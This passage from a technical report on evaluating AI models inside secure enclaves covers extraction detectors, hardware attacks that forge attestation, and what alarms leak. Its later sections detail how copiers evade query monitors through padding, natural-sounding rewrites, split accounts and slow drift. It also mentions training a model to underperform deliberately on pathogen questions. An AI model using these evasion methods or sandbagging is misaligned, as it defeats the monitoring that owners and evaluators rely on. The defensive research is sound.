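
It is probably best to use both kinds of detector and raise an alarm if either fires. Ordinary code would check the number of items, the repeats and the answer lengths, MMD would compare the queries with the reference traffic, and the language model would answer a few narrow questions about whether the test makes sense. An injection could then suppress only the language model's alarm. But there would be more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest evaluations, together they could flag up to 2 percent.

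### Why the detector has to remember earlier tests

An enclave that deletes everything at shutdown also deletes the detector's record of past queries. An evaluator could take advantage of this by spreading extraction over many small tests. For example, Liu, Guo and Dong found that when a tenth of the queries came from extraction, MMD caught 93.6 percent of 1,500-query windows but only 4.8 percent of 100-query windows. If the detector restarted after every 100 queries, the chance of at least one alarm in 1,500 would be

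$$1 - (1 - 0.048)^{15} \approx 52\%$$

assuming that the windows were independent. A limit on the total number of queries would fail completely, because the count would return to zero at each restart.

Saving the record on disk, encrypted so that only the same program can read it, does not prevent a *rollback*. The host controls the disk, so it can keep an old copy of the record and supply it at the next start. The old copy decrypts correctly because it is genuine, and encryption alone does not reveal that a newer one exists.

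*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) describes a case in which an evaluation partner may receive at most 100 answers with detailed token probabilities. After the hundredth, an attacker restores a snapshot of the machine from when the count was 20. If the snapshot includes the count, the attacker gets 80 more answers. Das proposes keeping the count in protected storage where it can only increase, and checking it before releasing each answer. The enclave also has to reserve a place in the count before each release, or two copies running at once could both use the last place.

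*Beyond Attestation* is one person's draft for the internet's main standards body, not a standard. Its demonstration program keeps the count in a database without hardware protection. Das also acknowledges that the scheme does not stop anyone from training a model on ordinary answers.

For occasional evaluations, the parties would not need special storage. After each test, the enclave would sign the new total and send it to both sides. The next enclave would not start until both had presented the same latest total, so the evaluator could not roll back the count without the owner's help.

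The total number of queries reveals almost nothing about the test, but MMD and SEAT need the earlier queries, or at least their embeddings, to find a pattern that runs across several tests. If the enclave saves them, anyone who breaks the encryption after the evaluation ends can recover information about the secret test. An evaluator with very sensitive items might reasonably prefer a strict limit on the total number of queries to a detector that stores earlier queries.

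### When a rival hosts the machine

Everything so far depends on the hardware working as its makers intend. Since 2025, researchers have shown that someone with physical access to the machine can defeat its protections cheaply.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that fits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through. It cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. The attack works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer who cannot read the data can still tell when it repeats.

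This is enough to steal the key that signs attestation reports. To produce a signature, the software reads a secret number a few bits at a time and uses each group to pick an entry from a table in memory. The attackers recorded the encrypted form of every table entry. They then observed which entries the software picked while producing just one signature, which let them recover the secret number and, from it, the signing key.

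The machine they attacked was fully up to date by Intel's standards. With the machine's key, they could sign a valid report for any software on an unprotected computer. They also passed Nvidia's check with a report from a GPU in a different computer. On AMD's latest processors, they extracted signing keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) points out that the attacker also needs control of the machine's operating system. That requirement would stop most people who broke into the building, but a host controls both the building and the operating system.

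Other attacks use similar equipment. In Battering RAM, a device in the memory slot makes several addresses lead to the same physical location. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes this as another way to extract secrets. Some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that the host of a first-generation AMD SEV-SNP processor can use such an attack to forge the processor's attestation reports.

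The manufacturers do not plan to protect current chips against the physical attacks. AMD rules out any mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying SEV-SNP was never designed to resist physical attacks, and Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no software update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

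These attacks undermine Trask and colleagues' claim that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break the enclave's guarantees. The pilot used Intel's TDX, which Chuang and colleagues broke without Intel's help. A host willing to tamper with its own machines can probably do the same. There is no sign that Google has done this. A large cloud company would risk its whole business if an employee exposed such an attack, though a government's intelligence service would have less to fear.

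The consequences depend on which side hosts. If the owner does, it could send the evaluator a forged attestation report from an unprotected machine and read the test items when they arrived. If the evaluator hosts, it could obtain the weights in the same way. It would then have no need to extract the model through queries, so even a perfect detector would be useless. If one of the two has to host, it should be the owner, because the evaluator can write a new test after a theft but the owner cannot recover stolen weights.

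A neutral host would be safer for both parties. Sakurai proposes a way to check that an enclave is on that host's premises. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in the evidence behind its attestation report. The host signs a certificate for every processor in its data centre, and the user checks that the identifier matches one of these certificates. An attacker using a key stolen from another machine would fail the check, because the key comes with that machine's identifier. The check adds about 5 milliseconds. It does not protect against a dishonest host, a case Sakurai explicitly excludes.

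Two rival states might not agree on any host. Gloria Z considers physical attacks on memory relatively easy for a government trying to cheat on a treaty, and doubts that states would rely on chips whose manufacturers are all based in one country. Anyone who holds a manufacturer's certification keys can produce valid reports for a chip that doesn't exist. Some companies now publish the designs of their security chips, but outsiders still have few ways to check how a factory made a particular chip.

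Such states could buy a single machine together, keep it in a room that both sides guard, and load the software with both sides' engineers present. This would be impractical for monitoring thousands of data centres, but an evaluation may need only one machine for a few days. Joint custody would make physical attacks much harder, although the chip could still contain a flaw that the manufacturer built in. Attestation was supposed to make much of this guarding and supervision unnecessary.

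### What the protection costs in speed

Encryption hardly slows the GPU's own calculations. Most of the slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and the GPU, and its size depends heavily on how well engineers have configured the software.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor sends the GPU an instruction. Producing one token can take hundreds of instructions, so the delays add up. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of instructions once and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step, encryption made each step take 2.41 times as long without the recording and 1.04 times as long with it. On real models, they measured a performance loss of 1 to 3 percent with good settings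 and 30 to 40 percent with standard ones. They work for a company that sells confidential computing, but they published the high figures as well as the low ones.

Other results fall within that range. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested the same combination of chips as the pilot and found that responses took 21 to 30 percent longer. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reported an overhead of less than 1 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs. An evaluation could tolerate even a 40 percent loss of speed, which would lengthen a ten-hour test to just under 17 hours.

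A detector that uses only the text of the queries adds very little processing time. In tests by Rajore and colleagues, BERT-Base, a language model similar in size to many sentence encoders, took 1.6 milliseconds per item on a protected H100. At that speed, it would process 5,000 queries in eight seconds.

Reading the model's activations, as FDINet does, is much slower with current tools. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports tests of a tool that copies out activations while a model runs. Encryption made the tool 33 to 38 percent slower, compared with about 5 to 7 percent for ordinary use of a model. The tool itself adds a far larger slowdown, because it prevents the software from replaying recorded instructions. In one set of measurements on encrypted hardware, a task took 0.49 seconds without the tool and 2.17 seconds with it. McCann-Sayles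 and Verma, whose company sells confidential computing, expect a better design could avoid some of the slowdown by recording and replaying the instructions for every layer except the ones under study.

### Why cryptography cannot yet replace the hardware

Secure multi-party computation would remove the need to trust a chip or its host, but it is still far too slow for large models. At the speed Rajore and colleagues measured in 2024 for a 7-billion-parameter model, their full test of 5,153 items would take almost 18 hours, compared with under five minutes in an enclave. The two machines would also have to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, the same test on a 700-billion-parameter model would take more than ten weeks. Their method also required both parties to know the model's architecture and to follow the protocol honestly, and rivals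 might refuse to do either.

The detector alone is small enough to run under multi-party computation. BERT-Base took 1.3 seconds per item this way, so 5,000 queries would take just under two hours. But the result would be useful only if the detector had received the same queries as the model, and the parties would still need the enclave to verify that.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. An owner could use one to prove that an answer came from a particular model without disclosing the weights. Gloria Z notes that producing such proofs slows a model down by several orders of magnitude. The proofs also wouldn't hide the evaluator's questions from the owner, who would have to run them through the model to produce the proof.

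## What the alarm tells the model owner

An enclave can keep the owner from reading the test items, but the owner still sees the alarm, which the detector computes from those items and which therefore reveals something about them. With an honest detector, the alarm usually reveals very little. But an owner that controlled the detector's rules could use the alarm to learn a fact of its choosing about the test.

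### How much an alarm can carry

A program that can produce $m$ different outputs releases at most $\log_2 m$ bits in each run. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) gives a short proof. The information an observer gains about a secret from the output cannot exceed the observer's uncertainty about the output before seeing it. That uncertainty is at most $\log_2 m$ bits, which it reaches when all $m$ outputs are equally likely. An alarm that is always 0 or 1 therefore releases at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit per run, however complicated the detector is.

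The count has to include every outcome the owner can tell apart. If the enclave sometimes crashes and sends nothing, there are three outcomes, and the limit rises to 1.58 bits. Appeals raise it further if the owner learns the verdicts. With at most two appeals, an evaluation can end in six ways: no alarm, an alarm that the evaluator doesn't contest, success on the first appeal, failure on the first with no second attempt, success on the second, or failure on both. The limit is then $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits.

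Over $k$ runs the owner can see up to $m^k$ different sequences of outcomes, so the limit grows to $k \log_2 m$ bits. Suppose the owner knows that a test covers exactly one of 1,024 pathogens. Ten one-bit alarms would identify it if each used a rule that fired on half of the remaining candidates. Running the same detector on the same test again would reveal nothing new, so the owner would need the evaluator to accept ten different rules.

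Most alarms release much less information than the limit. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) describes a program that checks a guess against a random 64-bit password. Its answer releases about $3.5 \times 10^{-18}$ bits on average, because it is almost certain to be no. If yes and no were equally likely, the answer would release a full bit. A detector that flags 1 percent of honest evaluations releases about 0.08 bits per honest evaluation on average.

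Averages can hide a rare outcome that reveals a great deal, such as a correct guess at the password. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) discusses measuring instead how much the output improves an observer's chance of guessing the secret. If the evaluator's test is equally likely to be any of 1,000 possible tests, the owner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming it. A one-bit alarm raises that to at most 2 in 1,000, because the owner can make only one best guess for each of the alarm's two outcomes. One bit therefore helps little in reconstructing a test, but it can fully answer a yes-or-no question.

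### A rule that searches for one pathogen

The owner could propose a detector with a hidden extra rule that fires whenever a query mentions a particular pathogen. If the evaluator works for a government, the detector's output might reveal what that government's intelligence agencies are worried about. The owner could also train its next model to deliberately underperform on questions about that pathogen, which would invalidate the test.

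The owner could hide this rule inside a detector that also catches extraction. In the earlier example, the detector catches 90 percent of extraction attempts and flags 1 percent of honest evaluations, and one evaluator in 200 is a copier. Genuine detections and ordinary mistakes together trigger alarms in only about 1.4 percent of evaluations. If the owner initially thought there was a 10 percent chance that the test covered the pathogen, an alarm would raise that to about 88 percent.

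The evaluator would probably win an appeal against the false accusation, since its test is honest, but the owner would already have the information.

A reviewer would easily spot a line of code that searched for the pathogen's name, but a trained neural network has no such line. *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain, Creţu and colleagues, 2023) showed what a supplier could hide in a network. It studied *client-side scanning*, a proposal for phones to check pictures against a list of known child abuse images before encrypting them. The phone uses a neural network to turn each picture into a short list of numbers, which should stay nearly the same if someone crops or resizes the picture.

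Jain and colleagues trained such a network to find copies of listed pictures and, secretly, to recognise one person's face. It identified that person 67 percent of the time and still found copies as well as an ordinary network did. It did not react to faces in general or recognise other people, so routine tests would be unlikely to expose the hidden function. An attacker could activate that function by adding just one illegal-looking picture to the list, and an auditor who checked the list would have found nothing out of place.

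Any extraction detector that relies on a trained network has the same weakness. An owner that supplied the sentence encoder for MMD could train it to place questions about one pathogen far from everything else. The effect might be too weak to matter, because MMD scores a whole window of queries and one unusual query would barely change the score. A language model that judges queries one at a time is more vulnerable. In either case, the parties should prefer a network that a third party published before negotiations began.

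### Why stopping early reveals more

If a detector stops the evaluation as soon as it finds something suspicious, the stopping point can reveal much more than one bit to the model owner. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, illustrate this with a program that counts up from zero, publishing each number, and gets stuck when it reaches a secret one. The last number published is the secret. Standard tools for checking information leaks accept this program, and programmers often defended that leniency by arguing that getting stuck reveals at most one bit.

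In a 5,000-item evaluation, the detector could stop the test after any item or let it finish. An owner hosting the machine could probably see when the GPU went idle and so distinguish up to 5,001 outcomes, which would reveal as much as 12.3 bits of information. If the evaluator had declared that items 2,001 to 2,500 were about viruses, an owner who saw the test stop at item 2,140 would know which subject had set off the detector.

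Askarov and colleagues proved that a program of this kind cannot reliably leak a long secret in a reasonable time, because each extra bit roughly doubles the counting required. This limit helps protect an encryption key, but the program could still leak a position in a 5,000-item test, since it would have to count no higher than 5,000.

The enclave should therefore run every query, compute the verdict at the end, and send it at a time fixed beforehand. Waiting adds little risk, because the answers stay inside the enclave until then. The detector should also do the same work in every run. For example, if a panel of language models examined the test only when MMD found an anomaly, the extra running time would reveal which stage had flagged the test. Gloria Z warns that timing and traffic volume can leak sensitive information, and that a processor's performance counters, which record its activity,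 can reveal an enclave's secrets.

Waiting until the end doesn't work if a human tester reads the answers during the session, because a copier could leave with most of the transcripts. As a compromise, the enclave could run the detector at ten fixed points and stop the session only at those points. The model owner would then see one of 11 outcomes, which reveals at most about 3.5 bits.

### Red and green lights in warhead inspection

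Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. To verify that a country is dismantling a warhead, they need to know that a sealed container holds the warhead's nuclear material, but they must not learn secrets about its design. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a device for this called an *information barrier*. A sensor measures the gamma rays coming from the container, and an electronic unit compares them with an agreed description. A green light means the declared material is present, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The unit then immediately deletes the measurements.

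The two countries designed the barrier together and built two prototypes, one in each country. They used both in a 2009 exercise in which Norway played a nuclear-armed state and radioactive cobalt stood in for bomb material.

A later paper, Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), reports tests on real plutonium. The exact mix of isotopes in a warhead may be secret, so the barrier checks only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. An inspector who could keep changing the threshold could halve the range of possible ratios with each reading, and ten readings would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The parties therefore have to fix the threshold in advance, and an evaluator should resist a series of new detector rules for the same reason.

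A coloured light is of little use unless both sides trust the device that controls it. The British and Norwegian designers used ordinary commercial parts in replaceable modules. The inspectors could ask the host to swap any module, then examine the one that was removed. The designers also wrote the software in both the programming language Ada and assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions, to find out which was easier to check. Rivals that bought a machine together for an evaluation could adapt the module-swapping idea by buying several identical machines and letting each side choose some to take apart.

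The 2015 paper describes the barrier, even with a joint design, as a research tool that would probably be challenging to use in practice. Some of the difficulty comes from the people involved. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes an exercise in which the monitors did not expect to have to justify rejecting a piece of equipment. The hosts expected an equal say, partly because a badly handled check could make it look as if they had broken the treaty. The monitors found the hosts' requests controlling, and the hosts became less confident that the monitors were sincere. An owner and an evaluator could avoid some of this by agreeing beforehand who may reject a detector and whether they must give reasons.

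The comparison is less helpful for deciding whether to keep the rules secret. Both parties to an inspection can know the plutonium threshold, because knowing it does not change what an object is made of. The host would need physical materials and effort to try to fool the sensor, whereas an evaluator can change its queries just by typing.

### Open rules or secret ones

An evaluator with a full copy of the detector can run its real test through it privately before the owner receives any alarm. An honest evaluator would find out whether anything in the detector reacted to the test, even if it did not understand how the network worked, and could object or withdraw. An evaluator trying to copy the model could revise its queries until they passed. Keeping the detector's rules secret would prevent these trial runs, but the evaluator could no longer check what the owner was looking for.

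The dispute over scanning private messages involves the same conflict. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers object that phone users could not predict or audit what the software searched for. A government could add lawful material it disliked to the list of search targets, and only policy decisions would prevent this. They also cite a long-standing principle that a security system's design should not be secret. But openness also helps offenders. *Outside Looking In* (2022) points out that client-side scanning stores the full list of fingerprints on every user's device, where a malicious user might discover it.

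The European Union has argued about scanning messages since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law that would have covered encrypted ones. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted messages. As of late November, negotiators were still debating whether companies that voluntarily scan unencrypted messages may look for new material and grooming, and whether a judge must approve searches of specific targets. A temporary law allows voluntary scanning until April 2028. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the plan, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter opposing indiscriminate scanning.

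Agreement should be easier for an evaluation because it involves two organisations that choose to take part. Either can refuse a new rule, and nobody can add one secretly because doing so would change the enclave's fingerprint. But an evaluator may depend on the owner for access to the model, and may feel unable to refuse if the owner asks for slightly broader rules each year.

### Checking rules without publishing them

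One compromise is to publish the detector's code, encoder and reference traffic but keep the threshold secret. The owner would publish a hash of the threshold combined with some random digits, so that it could not change the threshold later. The random digits would prevent the evaluator from finding the threshold by hashing every likely value. A secret threshold cannot single out a pathogen when everything else is open, because it only makes the detector more or less sensitive overall.

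The parties would still need to agree on a permitted range for the threshold, or the owner could choose one that flagged every test. A cautious copier would keep its score below the bottom of that range, so keeping the threshold secret would help catch only copiers who took risks. The enclave could achieve the same thing by drawing the threshold at random from the range, which would give the evaluator no reason to suspect the owner's choice.

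Another option is to let a neutral party read rules that the evaluator cannot. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) sketches a version of this for lists of abuse images. The organisations that keep the list would publish its fingerprint, any search would fail if its list did not match that fingerprint, and an outside auditor would confirm that the list contained only abuse images. An attested enclave already provides the first two protections.

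In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) developed cryptographic methods that let outside groups certify the list, let the operator prove that a particular lawful picture is not on it, and ensure that users eventually receive notice of false matches. In an evaluation, the owner might similarly prove that a public question about a pathogen did not trigger its secret rules. The evaluator should ask about several hundred pathogens, because asking about only one would reveal its interest. Some months later, the enclave could also reveal to the evaluator which rule had fired, so that the owner could not use a malicious rule indefinitely without the evaluator noticing.

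These checks work best for lists, because a picture is either on the list or not. Jain and colleagues' network would have passed an audit of its list, so a reviewer of a secret detector would also need to examine the network and how the owner trained it. Rival states may not find a reviewer they both trust to do this.

They could instead put five secret detectors to a majority vote, as with the panel of language-model judges. A dishonest detector could then affect the result only when the other four split evenly. If each of those four wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest tests, independently of the others, the chance of an even split would be

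$$6 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99^2 \approx 0.06\%$$

The dishonest supplier's hidden rule would therefore almost never affect what the owner saw. If each honest detector wrongly flagged 10 percent of tests, the chance of the rule affecting it would rise to 4.9 percent.

A majority vote conflicts with the advice to run a statistical detector alongside a language model and raise an alarm if either fires, because under that rule one rigged detector could trigger the alarm alone. The parties could combine the two rules by letting a detector trigger the alarm alone only if both sides can fully inspect it, and requiring a majority vote for alarms from secret detectors.

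### Adding errors on purpose

The enclave could also make the alarm less revealing by sometimes reporting the wrong verdict. Suppose it reports the detector's verdict truthfully with probability 0.75 and reverses it otherwise. An owner that received a 1 could not be sure that the detector had fired, because a 1 would be only three times as likely if it had as if it had not:

$$\frac{P(1 \mid \text{fired})}{P(1 \mid \text{did not fire})} = \frac{0.75}{0.25} = 3$$

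This number is the *likelihood ratio*. Privacy researchers measure *privacy loss* by its natural logarithm, which here is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. A loss of zero would mean that the owner learned nothing from the alarm. If the detector fired only on a particular pathogen, and the owner started out thinking there was an even chance that the test covered it, a 1 would make the owner 75 percent sure that it did, instead of certain.

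These deliberate errors would ruin a detector that flags 90 percent of copiers and 1 percent of honest evaluations. With the errors, it would flag $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 70$ percent of copiers and $0.01 \times 0.75 + 0.99 \times 0.25 = 25.5$ percent of honest evaluations. The table shows the effect of different error rates, again assuming one evaluator in 200 is a copier.

| Chance of a truthful report | Likelihood ratio | Privacy loss | Copiers flagged | Honest evaluations flagged | Alarms that are real |
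|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 90% | 1% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.6 | 89.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.2 | 82% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.1 | 70% | 25.5% | 1.4% |

No setting in the table gives both sides much of what they want. At 0.75, among 20,000 evaluations, the number of copiers who escape detection would rise from 10 to 30, and false alarms would rise from 199 to about 5,075. A quarter of honest evaluators would have to appeal, and the owner would learn more from each appeal. At 0.99, the detector would still be fairly useful, but the owner in the pathogen example would be 99 percent sure after seeing a 1.

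Random errors are better suited to surveys, where researchers want an average over thousands of people and the errors largely cancel out, than to an owner's decision about one evaluation. The same cancelling can harm the evaluator if the owner receives repeated reports on one test. If the enclave drew a new error each time it ran the same detector on that test, the majority of nine reports would be correct 95 percent of the time. The enclave would therefore have to store its first report and repeat it.

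The enclave would also have to release or withhold the transcripts according to the altered verdict, because the owner could otherwise learn the true verdict from whether the evaluator had received its results. The 30 copiers whom the enclave reported as honest would therefore receive all their transcripts.

The parties could instead agree not to alert the owner. If the detector fired, the enclave would withhold the transcripts and tell only the evaluator. The owner would have the same protection against copying, and could learn about the test only indirectly, for example if the evaluator never published results. But the owner would not know that someone had tried to copy its model, so it could not investigate or refuse to work with that evaluator again. An owner that mainly wants to keep transcripts from a copier might accept this, but one that wants to deter copying probably would not.

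## How an evaluator could evade the detector

An evaluator who wants to copy the model without being caught has to send queries that are useful for training the copy but don't trigger the detector. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this against detectors on ordinary APIs. Most of these methods also make the copy worse, so an owner needs to know how much each one degrades the copy as well as how often it evades detection.

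### Asking ordinary questions

A copier can avoid sending unusual queries, which Juuti and colleagues' PRADA detector relies on, by collecting natural examples from public sources. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) found that its detector for image classifiers became less effective as the copier's pictures became more similar to the model's training data. It concluded that a copier with a large supply of similar pictures would look like an honest customer. Asokan, in *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, calls detecting a powerful but realistic copier "difficult/impossible" and prefers to deter copying by identifying stolen models afterwards.

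In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in text detectors, which flagged at most one in 20 batches drawn from a pool of mostly human-written prompts.

But natural questions may teach a student less. Snigdha Chandan Khilar, an independent researcher, measured this in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. A small Qwen model trained on 7,550 generated maths questions gained 12.6 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When trained instead on the same number of real chatbot prompts from one cluster of topics, it gained 6.0 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, with a standard error of about 2 points.

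An evaluator trying to copy the model can probably narrow that gap by choosing public questions on the right subject. No detector that uses only the queries handles this well, so the owner's best defense is to limit which answers leave the enclave.

### Padding with innocent queries

A copier with more specialised queries can mix them with innocent ones, if it has enough of those. *HODA* (2021) describes a detector for image classifiers that compares how hard a customer's pictures are for the model with how hard honest customers' pictures are. A copier needs easy pictures as padding to evade it, and these turned out to be very rare in collections unrelated to the model's task, although innocent text is much easier to find.

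Khilar ran the most thorough test of padding so far, using WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations, and treating each internet address as one account. Khilar added 50 colluding accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week. Each sent about 33, roughly as many as a typical honest account. Detectors that judged each account separately caught the campaign in at most 1 percent of weeks.

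Khilar's own monitors look for groups of accounts instead. They summarise the topics each account asks about and compare them with the previous four weeks of traffic. The difference is a vector. Its direction shows which topics the account asks about unusually often, and its length shows how unusual the account is.

- The *two-scale test* picks out a group of accounts with long arrows that point the same way. It then checks whether the group concentrates on a broad topic without sending many near-duplicates.
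- *Hollowed selection* picks the group by direction alone, then applies the same check.
- *Multi-outlier selection* works like hollowed selection but checks up to 20 candidate groups and keeps the highest score.

Direction matters because padding shortens an arrow without turning it. Suppose two colluding accounts each have the arrow $(6, 0)$, where the first number stands for maths and the second for chemistry. An honest chemistry student has $(0, 10)$. The two-scale test effectively multiplies arrows together, so the colluding pair scores $6 \times 6 = 36$, while the student scores $10 \times 10 = 100$ when compared with itself. If half of each colluder's queries are padding, the arrows shrink to $(3, 0)$ and the pair's score falls to 9. Hollowed selection ignores comparisons of an account with itself and divides out the lengths:

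$$\frac{y_a \cdot y_b}{\lVert y_a \rVert \, \lVert y_b \rVert}$$

The colluding pair scores 1 with or without padding, and the student, who resembles neither of them, scores 0. Real padding also adds noise, so the arrows never line up this neatly.

Khilar developed the monitors on 24 weeks of traffic, then ran them once, without changing them, on 17 later weeks. The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm because of the added accounts.

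| Added traffic | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated maths questions | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, half padded with real prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Least detectable campaign | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Honest maths test from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Honest maths test from three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Against padding, hollowed selection did better with a different text encoder (89 percent) and when it monitored each week's whole population (96 percent). It is therefore the best available defense against padding on an ordinary API. But the colluders made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts in these tests, far more than they would at a large company. When they made up 2.5 percent or less, no monitor detected them at a useful rate while keeping false alarms acceptably low.

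Accounts that work together on an unusual topic set off the monitors whatever their purpose, as the rows for honest tests show. Honest users also coordinate, for instance when students in a class have the same homework. Khilar found that a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive honest group that week.

### The least detectable campaign

Khilar also worked out which campaign would be hardest to detect. It consists of prompts that real users sent, with the useful ones appearing more often than usual. If a share $p$ of ordinary queries is useful to the copier, then among $n$ queries an ordinary group would send $pn$ useful ones anyway. Beyond those, the copier can add only about

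$$m \approx \sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n \ln(1/\alpha)}$$

before an ideal monitor with false alarm rate $\alpha$, which already knew which accounts to watch, could expect to catch it. In WildChat, 1.48 percent of the queries were in the maths region. Over twelve weeks the campaign would send about 19,700 queries, of which 291 would be about maths anyway. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, the formula allows 51 more.

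The campaign in the table did not keep to this strict limit. Half of its prompts were about maths, but Khilar's monitors still missed it nearly every time.

### What the copies learned

To measure how much evasion reduces the benefit of copying, Khilar trained student models on the questions and answers each campaign would have collected. The main student was SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model that could solve 3.5 percent of the GSM8K problems before training. The table shows its gains in percentage points.

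| Queries | All maths | Half padded | Least detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 3.9 | Not tested |
| 3,000 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 15.9 | 12.1 | 1.5 |

The padding did not improve the student's maths, so a padded campaign of $n$ queries helped about as much as an unpadded one of $n/2$. On an ordinary API, the copier can make up for this by sending twice as many queries.

The least detectable campaign raised the student's score by only 2.2 points, or about nine extra problems out of 400. The result for 10,000 queries is less informative because Khilar had only 2,933 real maths prompts and had to reuse some.

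A copier could write useful questions that sound like real users. Khilar had a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrite 5,000 maths problems in the style of WildChat messages. A classifier trained to tell the rewrites from real messages labelled only 395 of them as real. When Khilar resampled the rewrites to match real prompts as closely as possible, they evaded every monitor and gave a gain of 4.4 points, the most that any undetected campaign achieved. That is 42 percent of the gain from 3,000 openly suspicious queries.

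This last figure is the most likely to be out of date. A 1.5-billion-parameter model writes poorly compared with the models a serious copier would have in 2026, and better rewrites might be more convincing and more useful. The whole comparison also used just one very small student, two training runs per campaign, and answers taken from datasets and chat logs instead of a live model.

### Drawing out a skill the student already has

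The results were different for a student that could already do some maths. A Qwen model with 500 million parameters, which initially scored 34 percent on GSM8K, gained 9.8 points from 100 maths questions and 8.6 points from 900. Padding half the questions made no measurable difference. Khilar concludes that the student already had the skill and that the first hundred examples taught it the expected answer format. Khilar calls this *elicitation*, and reserves *extraction* for teaching a student something it could not do before.

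A copier that needs only 100 answers for elicitation can hide them in almost any test without giving anything up. But the owner may lose little, because the Qwen student learned from a public dataset, and a copier could get the same benefit without querying the owner's model.

Owners have more reason to worry about abilities that the copier's model lacks and that public data cannot teach. To copy such an ability, the copier needs many useful answers, which gives a detector more evidence. It isn't always clear whether an ability falls into this group, because a copier may have a strong general model that lacks one specialised skill.

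### Splitting the campaign

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* judged detectors unlikely to catch a campaign spread over very many accounts, even if they keep a record of past queries. According to Khilar, evading SEAT takes 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts as a copier would otherwise need. Accounts are cheap on an ordinary API, and the largest campaign Anthropic has reported used more than 3,500 of them for over 151 million exchanges.

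Relays are even harder to detect. A relay resells access to the model, passes on its customers' real requests, and keeps the answers for training. Anthropic reported one relay that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. Customers give a relay a steady supply of prompts that are both useful and natural. A rival AI company acting as an evaluator would have the same advantage, because it could build its test from its own users' questions.

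An attacker can spread its queries over several accounts, but an evaluator would need to run several evaluations to do the same. A signed query total carries over from one enclave to the next, which prevents a single evaluator from splitting its campaign over several sessions. Allied institutes could still each run a modest test and pool the transcripts. Ten tests with 5,000 answers each would give them 50,000 answers.

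If several institutes split an extraction campaign between them and each has its own detector, no detector covers the whole campaign. Khilar tested a similar case by dividing a population of accounts into small groups with one colluder in each, and every monitor failed in all 352 tests. One detector for all evaluators of a model would help, but it would have to store data about several institutes' secret tests. It might also raise false alarms when friendly institutes used similar questions for legitimate evaluations.

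A simpler defense is to limit the total number of answers released per model instead of per evaluator. The owner can also count known allies as one party. Knowing some allies can help the owner find the rest. Khilar found that a monitor starting from 30 percent of the colluding accounts could find 96 to 100 percent of them, though that result used thresholds and a campaign size that a real owner wouldn't know exactly.

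A copier can also spread its campaign over time, so that the detector comes to treat it as normal. When Khilar's campaign grew slowly during the eight weeks used to set the thresholds, detection fell from 98 to 32 percent with hollowed selection and from 89 percent to zero with multi-outlier selection.

This could happen in an evaluation if the reference traffic came from the evaluator's own retired tests and those tests contained extraction queries. Liu, Guo and Dong found that when 1 percent of the reference queries came from extraction, the share of windows MMD detected fell from 59.7 to 31 percent, for windows in which 5 percent of the queries were extraction queries. The parties should therefore take the reference traffic from several sources and freeze it before the first test.

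### Rehearsing against an open detector

Liu, Guo and Dong tested how much a copier could gain by adjusting its queries to a known detector, MMD. The copier's target was a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The copier favoured queries that kept the MMD score low in one version of the attack and picked queries close to ordinary traffic in the other.

| Query selection | Windows flagged at 5% extraction | Student accuracy |
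|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 76.4% |
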